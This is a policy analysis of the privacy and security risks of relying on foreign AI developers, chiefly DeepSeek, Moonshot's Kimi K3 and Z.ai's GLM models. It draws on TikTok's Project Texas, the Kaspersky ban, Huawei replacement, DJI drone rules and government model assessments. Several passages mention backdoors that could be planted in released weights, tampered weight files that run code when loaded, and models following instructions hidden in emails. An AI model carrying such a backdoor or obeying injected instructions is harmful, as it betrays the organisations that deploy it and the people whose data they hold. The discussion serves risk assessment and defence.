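South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their consent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025). One of the companies, Volcengine, received the full text of prompts. DeepSeek said it needed the transfers for security and to improve its interface, but the commission replied that neither purpose required sending whole prompts. An official added that ChatGPT and similar services also send data abroad, and that DeepSeek's fault was failing to tell users or ask permission.

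One of the more alarming clauses in DeepSeek's policy said the company collected users' keystroke patterns and rhythms, but it seems never to have done so. DeepSeek told the commission that it had written the clause while still designing the service and had never gathered such data.

None of these investigators reported that the Chinese government had obtained anyone's data. But they could not rule it out, because a government request to DeepSeek in Hangzhou would not appear in an iPhone's network traffic.

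### What DeepSeek changed

DeepSeek withdrew its app from South Korean stores in February 2025 and let users opt out of training from March 17. It stopped sending prompts to Volcengine on April 10, added age checks and published a Korean privacy policy. Downloads resumed on April 28, although Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports that DeepSeek only partially accepted the Personal Information Protection Commission's recommendations. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* lists the case as concluded on November 27, 2025.

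DeepSeek told Italy's data-protection authority in January 2025 that EU law didn't apply to it. The next day, the authority banned it from processing Italians' data, and the ban was still in force a year later. DeepSeek appointed an EU representative in May 2025, after pressure from the Greek regulator. As of early 2026, the company offered Europeans no option to keep their data outside China.

In June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Both kept it in their German stores, so an app's presence in an official store doesn't show that a regulator considers it lawful.

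Christakis and Raj think DeepSeek cooperated in Korea partly because the commission had a record of tough enforcement. Christakis notes that the commission had ordered companies to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. A company has far less power over DeepSeek than a regulator does, and it shouldn't assume that a fix made for Korean users applies to its own staff.

### How agents widen the flow

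A chatbot's host receives what people type or upload, whereas an agent selects much of the material it sends. Suppose an employee types one sentence asking an agent to find out why a customer's invoice is wrong. The agent opens the customer's folder, and every document it reads becomes part of its next request to the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the documents go there too.

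Agent software often sends the whole conversation again at each step, because many model APIs keep no memory between requests. An agent that reads 20 documents of 2,000 tokens each, one per step, sends

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 tokens,

although the employee typed perhaps 20. Most of that is repetition. But the 40,000 tokens of actual documents may include salaries, another customer's address or a password that somebody left in a settings file. If the host keeps logs like the ones Wiz found, the password ends up in them as well.

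An agent also sends data to companies other than the model's host. To check on a supplier, it may put the supplier's name and the details of a dispute into a search engine. Self-hosting the model doesn't prevent this, although a strict firewall can.

The head of the Dutch data-protection authority, Aleid Wolfsen, warned in February 2025 that users who uploaded other people's details to DeepSeek might be sending that information to China without those people's knowledge. An AI agent with access to a shared drive can upload such details thousands of times without anyone deciding to. To know where its data goes, an organization therefore has to list what each agent can open, as well as what staff may type.

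### TikTok's Project Texas

Project Texas was an ambitious attempt to keep a foreign owner, ByteDance, away from its customers' data. TikTok designed it to persuade the US government to let ByteDance keep the app, which had about 170 million American users. ByteDance negotiated the terms with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, the government panel that reviews foreign ownership of American businesses, and submitted a draft agreement in August 2022.

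Under the plan, a new subsidiary called TikTok U.S. Data Security would control Americans' data, and the government would approve its directors. Oracle, an American company, would store the data in its cloud and control access to it. Oracle would also inspect TikTok's source code and build the app from the code it had inspected, which would have avoided the mismatch that troubled Huawei's inspectors in Britain. Outside auditors would check compliance, and the government could order TikTok to suspend its American service if it broke the terms. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told Congress in March 2023 that the company had spent about $1.5 billion on the project. TikTok later told a court that it had spent more than $2 billion.

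Data kept getting through while TikTok was building the barrier. In June 2022, BuzzFeed News reported that engineers in China had repeatedly accessed Americans' data, based on recordings of internal meetings. That December, ByteDance admitted that employees had used TikTok data to try to identify journalists' sources. In January 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that managers sometimes told staff to share data with ByteDance colleagues without going through official channels.

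Inspecting the code would also have been a huge job. The Justice Department told the court that TikTok had 2 billion lines of code and that Oracle expected a review to take three years. ByteDance's engineers would have kept changing the code in the meantime.

The government rejected the plan because it would still have let some data reach ByteDance and left the company's engineers in China involved in the recommendation algorithm. Officials also doubted they could detect violations and didn't trust ByteDance to comply in good faith. TikTok replied that the government had stopped negotiating without explaining what was wrong with the draft. That complaint about the process is fair, but no better draft could have made officials trust ByteDance.

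In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores and hosting. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on January 17, 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*. The justices relied on the government's concern about data collection. They noted that TikTok could obtain names, photos and notes from a user's contact list, which may include people who have never used the app. They found that the government had enough latitude to reject Project Texas, without deciding whether it would have worked.

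President Trump delayed enforcement several times. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over Americans' data and the American version of TikTok's algorithm. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each hold 15% of it. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit, and still runs TikTok's advertising and shopping businesses in the United States. The venture keeps the data in Oracle's cloud and retrains the algorithm there, which preserves much of Project Texas under different owners.

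### What self-hosting solves

Project Texas was difficult because TikTok still needed ByteDance's engineers to write updates and maintain the algorithm, and they needed some users' data to do so. TikTok spent $2 billion on a barrier that was only partial. A company that runs downloaded weights needs nothing more from the developer, so it can block its connection to the developer completely for the price of some servers and an administrator's time.

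As Christakis points out, self-hosting doesn't fix weaknesses in the model itself. The risk also depends on which copy an organization downloads. Protect AI, a security firm, found no vulnerabilities in DeepSeek-R1's official weights, but it found altered versions that could run code when loaded, and that code could send data outside the organization.

Self-hosting also makes the organization responsible for its own logs. A hospital's staff can leave a database of prompts open to the internet as easily as DeepSeek's staff did.

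The American government also complained that China could use TikTok's algorithm to influence what Americans saw. Self-hosting a model doesn't remove any similar slant from its answers.

### Rules on sending data abroad

The European Union's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires personal data to keep equivalent protection when an organization transfers it abroad. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection judged DeepSeek's transfers unlawful because the EU has not recognized China's protection as adequate and DeepSeek had not shown that it provided equivalent protection itself.

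Christakis doubts this reasoning. Under EU regulators' own guidelines, people who type into DeepSeek's app give their data directly to a company in China, which isn't legally a "transfer" because no other organization passed the data on. DeepSeek still has to follow the GDPR's other rules, including those on security and on having a legal basis for using the data.

This objection is little help to a European firm that sends its customers' details to DeepSeek's API, because the firm is itself transferring the data and must follow the EU's transfer rules. The EU has no adequacy decision for China, so the firm would normally have to sign standard contractual clauses with DeepSeek and assess whether Chinese law would let DeepSeek honor them.

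Encryption is the usual remedy when the assessment finds a problem, but a hosted model normally needs the prompt unencrypted. In 2020 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, could not think of a technical measure that would make it acceptable to send personal data to a cloud service that needs it in readable form, in a country where the authorities have excessive powers to access it. A European firm would therefore find it very hard to justify sending personal data to DeepSeek's hosted service, however good the contract.

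Storing data in Europe may not be enough to protect it. In May 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could access European users' data remotely without adequate protection. A buyer should ask where the servers are and where the people who can access the data are located.

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but since April 8, 2025, a Justice Department rule has limited access to Americans' bulk sensitive data by companies and people linked to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. Even with names removed, the rule covers health or financial data on more than 10,000 people, precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, or genomes of more than 100 people, counted over 12 months.

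A clinic that sent DeepSeek's API the records of 30 new patients a day would pass the health threshold in about 11 months. The rule would then allow the service contract only if the clinic met CISA security requirements, which are meant to stop the foreign company from seeing usable data. It is hard to use a hosted model under that condition, as it is under the European rules. The rule would let the clinic run DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, as long as nobody linked to the listed countries had access to the data. A small accountancy firm with 400 clients would fall below the financial threshold, so it would have to decide for itself whether to send their data to China.

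### A European user of an American service

For a company in Lyon, OpenAI's service raises the same questions as DeepSeek's. The company's prompts may go to the United States, and it can't trace them past the first server. But its legal position is easier with OpenAI, because in 2023 the European Commission recognized US data protection as adequate for companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. A buyer should check that its provider has joined, and should have standard contractual clauses ready in case the framework fails. The EU's highest court struck down the framework's two predecessors in 2015 and 2020. A lower EU court upheld the current one in September 2025, but the French politician who had challenged it appealed.

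American developers have had privacy failures too. Italy's regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023, partly for poor disclosure of the kind it later criticized in DeepSeek. The regulator lifted the ban within weeks, after OpenAI made changes, but fined the company €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI appealed the fine. Also in March 2023, OpenAI disclosed that a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's chats and might have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of its paying subscribers.

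OpenAI has a better record than DeepSeek of fixing problems raised by European regulators, and it offers business customers storage in Europe. The company in Lyon should still ask whether OpenAI's staff in the United States can open the data stored there. Christakis and Raj add that keeping DeepSeek out may leave Europe more dependent on American providers.

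## What a developer's government can demand

Even if a European company negotiates good terms with OpenAI or DeepSeek, a government can override them by ordering the developer to hand over data, alter the product or stop supplying it. How much each order affects the customer depends on how the customer uses the model.

| Order to the developer | Developer's app or API | Installed software that updates itself | Weights already downloaded |
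|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over data | Covers prompts, files and logs | Covers whatever the software sends back | Yields nothing, because the developer receives nothing |
| Alter the product | Can take effect at once, perhaps unnoticed | Arrives with the next update | Affects only later versions |
| Stop supply | Takes effect at once | Ends updates, so the installed copy goes out of date | Affects only later versions |

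None of these orders can affect weights that a company has already saved on its own disks. But having a saved copy protects the company only against orders given after the release. If a government had made the developer plant a backdoor beforehand, every downloaded copy would contain it. The company's own government can also forbid it to run the weights.

### China's National Intelligence Law

Foreign governments most often cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017). Article 7 requires every organization and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law." It also requires them to keep what they learn about that work secret, so a developer that received a request could not warn its customers.

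Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organizations and citizens for help. The Chinese verb can mean either "request" or "require", and Du and Yu (2020) translate it as "require". Anyone who obstructs intelligence work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The law also requires the agencies to act lawfully and respect people's rights, and it lets anyone report abuses. But the agencies don't need a judge's approval to make a request, and the law doesn't define intelligence work or mention backdoors.

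Murray Scot Tanner, a specialist on China's security services, reads the 2017 National Intelligence Law broadly. In WITA's *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, he writes that the earlier Counterespionage Law required organizations to prevent and stop spying, while the 2017 law repeatedly obliges them to help the state's own intelligence officers.

Huawei's lawyers read the law narrowly. In 2018 the Beijing law firm Zhong Lun told American regulators that Chinese officials had no legal authority to make a manufacturer plant backdoors in its products. Huawei also maintained that the law didn't apply to its subsidiaries outside China. But in 2019 the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded that the law could apply to Chinese groups' foreign subsidiaries and to Chinese citizens living abroad. This dispute matters when a developer serves foreigners from a subsidiary in, for example,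 Singapore, but it doesn't affect users of DeepSeek's own service, because the company and its servers are in China.

Donald Clarke, a scholar of Chinese law at George Washington University, criticized Zhong Lun for assuming that the wording of a statute limits what Chinese officials can do in practice. Jeremy Daum of Yale thinks foreign critics read too much into China's intelligence law, but he also thinks concern about the state's influence over companies doesn't depend on that law. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, a Canadian government intelligence publication, notes that the law partly put existing practice into writing.

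These writers disagree more about the statute than about a developer's practical position. Zhong Lun's reading would help a buyer only if DeepSeek could rely on it to refuse an order, and a company that has to keep the order secret would struggle to contest it. In February 2025 the Chinese foreign ministry said that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would, but a buyer has no way to check that claim.

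The Chinese government openly uses its power to alter models by making developers test their models' answers on political subjects before a public launch. Ordering a hidden backdoor would be much more serious, and there is no public evidence that it has ordered one in a published model.

### American powers over American developers

American officials can demand foreigners' data too. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider that receives a valid warrant must produce data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act goes further by letting intelligence agencies compel American providers to help collect the communications of non-Americans abroad. A court approves the general procedures each year but not each target. Congress passed section 702 in 2008 and has renewed it several times.

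In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said he couldn't, but added that it had never happened. A European customer that pays OpenAI for storage in Europe faces a similar risk, because an American company still controls the data.

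The government's power to make a company alter its product is less settled. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court ruled on it. Ten years later, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without its usage restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Act is a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth punished the company in a different way instead of invoking the Act.

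Apple and Anthropic could challenge government demands publicly in court, where judges sometimes rule against the government. No Chinese AI developer is publicly known to have done the same. A European buyer therefore has good reason to worry less about secret changes to an American model than to a Chinese one. The option of going to court is less reassuring about data, because a foreigner whose messages an agency collects under section 702 will probably never find out.

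### When a government stops supply

On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but it considered the bypass too minor to justify a recall.

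The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Customers had been without the models for 18 days. By comparison, a cloud service that promises 99.9% availability can be down for less than nine hours a year, and such promises commonly exclude outages caused by government orders.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported that officials in Brussels began assessing the effects on European users. European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reported that European businesses were unsettled to learn that a foreign government could cut off systems they used every day, without warning or appeal.

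The immediate damage was probably small, because Anthropic's other models kept running and few customers could have come to depend on models released only days earlier. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) argued that week that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do most of the same work, and correctly predicted that Washington would restore access. The same order against a model that a hospital had used for a year would do far more harm.

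China may soon restrict supply as well. On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for defense or critical infrastructure. It could restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities, according to Chan (2026), *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

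The draft excludes technology already public through open-source releases, so it should not affect K3's published weights. It also excludes access through APIs, websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry promised simplified licensing for open-source exports, but a future model of K3's size might still need permission before its developer could publish the weights. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers the day the draft appeared, and public consultation closed on November 15.

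The exemptions could affect foreign companies that self-host K3. If Beijing approved a successor only as a hosted service, they would have to keep the old model, switch developers or start sending their prompts to China. The draft might never have that effect, but Reuters had reported in July that Chinese officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models. A buyer that chooses Chinese open weights for their independence shouldn't assume the next version will also be free to download.

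### Kaspersky

Kaspersky is the main precedent for banning a product because of what a government could make its developer do. The Moscow company's antivirus software was popular in the United States, and some federal agencies used it. On September 13, 2017, Acting Homeland Security Secretary Elaine Duke directed civilian agencies to find the software within 30 days and start removing it within 90.

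Duke cited ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, Russian laws that could compel the company to help, and the software's broad access to files. Antivirus software has to open almost every file on a computer, runs with high privileges, receives constant updates, and may send suspicious files to its maker for analysis.

That October, the Wall Street Journal reported that Russian hackers had used Kaspersky's software to find secret National Security Agency files on a contractor's home computer. Kaspersky confirmed that its software had copied an archive of the agency's hacking tools after flagging them as malware, but said it had deleted the archive without sharing it. If Kaspersky's account is true, ordinary antivirus work had brought American secrets to a company in Moscow without any order from the Russian government.

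Congress's own ban on federal use became law in December 2017. Kaspersky sued, arguing that the law was an unconstitutional bill of attainder, meaning a law that punishes a particular party without a trial. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected the argument on November 30, 2018. The judges held that Congress had acted to protect government networks rather than to punish Kaspersky, and they accepted that Russia might exploit the software with or without the company's cooperation. They didn't rule on the merits of Duke's directive because striking it down would have changed nothing while the law remained in force.

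In October 2017, meanwhile, Kaspersky promised independent reviews of its source code and centers where governments and customers could examine it. The first center opened in Zurich in 2018, and the company began moving many foreign customers' data from Russia to Switzerland. Like TikTok with Project Texas, Kaspersky was trying to solve a jurisdictional problem with technical measures.

On June 20, 2024, the US Commerce Department announced a ban on Kaspersky's antivirus and security software that covered private companies and households as well as government. According to Just Security's summary of the decision, Russian law and the software's privileged access together created an unacceptable risk "regardless of how well the product performed". Commerce didn't have to prove that Kaspersky had ever carried out spying or sabotage for Moscow, and it judged the company's proposed safeguards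 inadequate.

New sales had to stop on July 20 and updates on September 29. That September, many American customers found that Kaspersky's software had replaced itself with UltraAV, another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky had arranged this to keep them protected and had emailed them about a transfer, but some hadn't expected a new program to install itself. The change wasn't hostile, but it showed that Kaspersky could still remove and install programs on its customers' computers.

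### From antivirus software to AI models

The case against Kaspersky relied on both Russian law and the company's continuing access to customers' computers. Some ways of using an AI model give the developer similar access.

Moonshot's desktop agent is the closest match to antivirus software. Agents of this kind can also open files and run commands, exchange data with the developer's servers and change with an update, so the same reasoning applies almost unchanged. Switching to an American agent program doesn't help much if that program still uses Moonshot's API, because the model's replies determine which commands the agent runs. Anyone who could alter those replies could control the agent, within the permissions the customer had given it.

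A hosted chatbot has no such control over the customer's machine. The concern about data still applies in full, because the developer receives all the prompts and its government could demand them. Sabotage would be harder, because a person would have to act on a bad answer. A travel agency that uses DeepSeek's website to write hotel descriptions has little to fear from data demands or sabotage.

The argument is weakest for downloaded weights run behind a firewall, because the developer lacks the continuing access that made the case against Kaspersky so strong. The remaining risk is that someone planted a backdoor before release.

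Unlike antivirus software, downloaded weights can also stay unchanged for years. Antivirus software needs new information about threats every day, so a customer can't examine each update before installing it.

A ban on Moonshot would also have less effect than the ban on Kaspersky, whose software quickly lost much of its value once the company could no longer send updates. If Moonshot were cut off from American customers, their downloaded copies of K3 would still work as before, so Commerce would have to act against the companies that run or host the model.

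### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon used a similar argument against an American developer in March 2026, when Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. In a memorandum supporting the decision, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation.

The evidence did not support this. In her August 27 order, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the department had deployed it, or see the department's prompts. Deployed models don't change by themselves, and cloud providers and the department test each new model before approving it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only reason for treating Anthropic differently was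 its distrust of the company.

Lin ruled that one of the designations was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. The rulings differ partly because the two laws define the risk differently. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that the person needs no bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

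Anthropic had told the D.C. Circuit that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". This is a fair point about any model a customer plans to upgrade. Self-hosting K3 protects a customer from changes to K3, but the customer must decide again whether to trust Moonshot when K4 appears. It can test K4 first and keep K3 if it doesn't like the results. The majority's point applies to every developer, so it is a poor reason for singling out one.

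Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the Act was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. This matters to foreign customers because it means Washington can influence how an American developer designs its products without ordering a change.

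The designation also affected companies outside the dispute. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with the company, and one partner replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

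### Banning a company or a category

The 2018 Act covers federal purchasing, so it can't stop a private bank from using DeepSeek, but the Commerce Department's technology-supply program can. The program grew out of a 2019 executive order and lets the department block transactions in technology from companies under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, such as China or Russia. Commerce used it against one company in the Kaspersky case and against a category of technology in its January 2025 rule on connected cars.

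The car rule covers the hardware and software that connect a vehicle to outside networks, and the software that drives automated vehicles. It bars this technology from suppliers with a sufficient link to China or Russia, from model year 2027 for software and model year 2030 for connectivity hardware. Carmakers must investigate their suppliers and declare that they comply.

A ban on one company is easier to understand than a category rule, and it lets officials base their decision on that company's record. But customers can switch to another developer subject to the same government, as they could after the order against DeepSeek. A rule covering every such developer prevents this, but it also bans suppliers that nobody has examined, and it needs a good technical definition of what it covers. Carmakers got several years to adapt, which is reasonable for cars, but an AI developer could release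 many new models in that time. Vendors would also have to trace which models are derived from banned ones.

The car rule generally lets carmakers keep using software that existed before March 17, 2026, provided that no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or changes it afterwards. Commerce thus treated software as more dangerous if a foreign supplier could still change it. A similar exemption would suit open weights well. It might let a company keep its existing copy of K3 but not download K4. The car rule also exempts most open-source software, but a model published without its training data and code might not qualify.

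No such rule for AI is in force. On July 8, 2026, Cooper (2026) relayed a CNBC report that the US government wanted to restrict companies' use of Chinese models. By September, according to Mozilla, it had decided against a ban. On October 20, the day after the government made public its order barring DeepSeek's AI from government systems, ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026) still described DeepSeek's open models as widely available in the United States.

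Private American companies can still use Chinese models outside government contracts, subject to the Justice Department's rule on bulk data. They should know how long it would take to replace one, because the policy could change quickly. Kaspersky's American customers had 101 days between the announcement of the ban and the last permitted update.

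## How fast scrutiny can be

An organization choosing a new AI model usually has to decide before any government has published an opinion on it, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time one does. Kaspersky's American customers, by contrast, knew their government's view of the product before they had to replace it.

### From release to published assessment

CAISI had published six assessments of Chinese models by early December 2026, including one with its British counterpart. The table shows the number of days between the developer's release of each model and the publication of its assessment.

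| Model | Release | Assessment published | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | 253 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | 30 at most |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 34 |

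Since late 2025, the wait for results has been about five weeks or less. It was much longer for R1, which DeepSeek had already updated once by the time NIST announced the results.

CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, after 22 days, and published its report nine days later. The full report is dated July 8 but gives Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so someone was still editing it on the day it came out. A company that waited for the report then had 28 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

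The seven days for Kimi K3 produced much less information. UK AISI and CAISI estimated its overall cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks, so their estimate was less certain than those for other models. They published it four days before Moonshot released the weights, and UK AISI planned to run its usual cyber tests once it could download the model. The first week provided no information for a hospital that wanted to know whether K3 would follow instructions hidden in an email.

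Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, caused part of the delay. It considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks of further safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights came out on August 25, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. CAISI took 23 days from that date. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation on October 30, 77 days after the announcement, according to 日本時事新聞.

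Most models never get a government assessment. In early December, NIST's news list showed no assessment of a Chinese model after GLM-5.3, although Chinese developers had kept releasing models. By then NIST had renamed CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing whether adversaries' systems contain backdoors among the center's duties, but none of the five assessments published by August reported a search for one.

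### The 72-hour proposal

Testing a model can take less time than deciding what to do with the results. Remler, who was at the State Department when R1 came out, writes in Just Security that he saw CAISI test the model within a week. The results then went unpublished for months because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them.

This is one official's recollection, and he worked in a different department. The report CAISI eventually published must include later work, since it covers models that didn't exist in January 2025. But if he is right, the government could have told buyers something useful about R1 while they were still deciding whether to use it.

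In June 2026, Remler complained that the assessments published so far had appeared weeks or months after CAISI finished the technical work. He proposed that the Commerce Department publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. None of the six assessments is known to have met that limit.

Three days is enough to run automated tests, such as standard programming problems and a list of known attacks. It leaves little time for people to write attacks tailored to the model, and such attacks made hijacking far more successful in CAISI's earlier experiment. A three-day evaluation would tend to find familiar weaknesses and miss others, and a hurried reader might assume the model has no weaknesses beyond those reported.

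Testers may not have the weights in time either. Moonshot and Z.ai each published their model's weights 11 days after announcing it. To test either model within 72 hours of its announcement, CAISI would have had to get early access or use the developer's own service. Using the service would have sent its test questions to the company it was testing, and the results might not apply to the downloaded model.

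A short report after three days would still help network defenders, who need to know quickly what attackers can now do. Companies choosing a model currently don't know whether an assessment is coming. The report would help them most if it listed what CAISI hadn't tested yet and gave a date for the remaining results, so that they could decide whether to wait.

### The order that vendors couldn't see

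Mullin's order against DeepSeek took effect when he issued it, but the government didn't file it for publication until 87 days after the date on the order, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). By then agencies could no longer request exceptions, and the public documents don't show whether any agency had requested one.

Suppose a vendor sold case-management software to a civilian agency and in August added a feature that ran on DeepSeek's weights. The agency was already under orders to remove such products, but unless the agency told it, the vendor could not have known until October. Only the agency could request an exception, and the deadline had passed by the time the vendor could explain that it needed three months to switch models.

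The order against Acronis took 69 days to appear in the government's database, and contractors' routine checks there would have missed it until then. A contractor can partly protect itself by asking each agency customer to pass on any order that affects its product, and by keeping a tested substitute for any model that officials have publicly criticized.

Secrecy can make sense if publicity would warn an attacker that investigators had found a break-in, but the public order reports no confirmed breach. DeepSeek was also entitled to advance notice, so it should have known what was coming before the American companies that built products on its models.

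### Replacing Huawei and ZTE

The United States has already suffered from one slow decision about Chinese technology. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's joint report.

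Congress didn't create a program to remove the equipment until March 2020, in the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act. Under the program, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the industry, would reimburse smaller carriers for replacing the equipment. That September, the FCC estimated the total cost at about $1.8 billion, based on the carriers' own figures, and in December Congress provided $1.9 billion.

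The estimate was much too low. When the FCC opened the program, carriers asked for about $5.6 billion, and the FCC judged $4.98 billion of that reasonable. The total rose partly because Congress had meanwhile allowed larger carriers to apply. The approved costs averaged nearly $40 million across the 126 successful applications.

This left a gap of $3.08 billion. In July 2022 the FCC told carriers that it could cover only about 40% of their approved costs. A carrier can't keep its network running with only 40% of a replacement, because the old and new equipment both have to serve the same area during the change. Some carriers said they might have to shut down their networks or leave the program. Congress closed the gap in December 2024 by letting the FCC borrow the money and repay it from a sale of radio frequencies. By then, more than 12 years had passed since the warning, and most of the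 carriers still had work to finish.

The carriers acted reasonably from their own point of view. They saved money on cheap equipment, and taxpayers later covered most of the cost of removing it. A carrier that had acted on the 2012 warning would have paid more for its equipment and received nothing from the program. An organization can create the same problem if one department saves money with a new model and another has to pay to replace it.

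The committees argue that AI models will be even harder to remove than radios on towers, because a model's derivatives are harder to find. But they estimate that replacing a model would take months rather than years, and the work doesn't require tower crews.

New models also came out quickly during their own investigation, which began in April 2026 and took seven months. In that time, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.

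### DJI and the one-year deadline

Congress set a deadline for reviewing DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the drones Americans fly. By 2024, police departments, farmers, surveyors and power companies relied on its drones. Section 1709 of a defense law signed on December 23, 2024, gave national security agencies one year to determine whether equipment from DJI and Autel, another Chinese drone maker, posed an unacceptable risk. If no agency decided in time, the FCC had to put the companies' equipment on its Covered List. The FCC can't authorize new equipment on that list, and without authorization nobody can legally sell a new drone model in the United States.

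During 2025, DJI wrote to several agencies urging them to begin the review and offering to cooperate. No agency has published a technical examination of DJI's products under the law.

On December 22, 2025, the day before the deadline, the FCC went further than the law required. Acting on a determination by a group of government agencies, it listed new drones and critical drone parts from every foreign country, along with the DJI and Autel equipment named in the law, so a French manufacturer faced the same restriction as DJI. People could keep flying DJI drones they already owned, and shops could keep selling models the FCC had previously authorized.

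The exceptions came afterwards. FCC (2026) shows four updates to the drone entry between January 7 and July 21, 2026. The entry now exempts drones on a list cleared by the Pentagon and those with enough American content, in both cases until 2028. It also exempts toy drones and any device that the Defense or Homeland Security Department approves individually.

The deadline led to a decision but no published inspection. Because a ban was the default, agencies that favored one had no reason to inspect DJI's products, and DJI had no way to make them. If the default had been to allow DJI, an agency that did nothing would have left it on the market, also without an inspection. A company that adopts a deadline with a default should name the person who will test the model and give that person time to do it, or the default will decide every case.

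Officials can also act quickly and correct their mistakes. On July 28, 2026, the FCC listed foreign-made power inverters, which convert the current from solar panels and batteries for use in buildings or on the grid. Twenty-three days later, it limited the entry to inverters that can feed the grid, after the Defense Department concluded that problems with the others would generally stay local. The department also clarified that the ban covered both wired and wireless connections. A company that canceled an order for off-grid inverters before the correction may still have done so unnecessarily.

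### The cost of waiting

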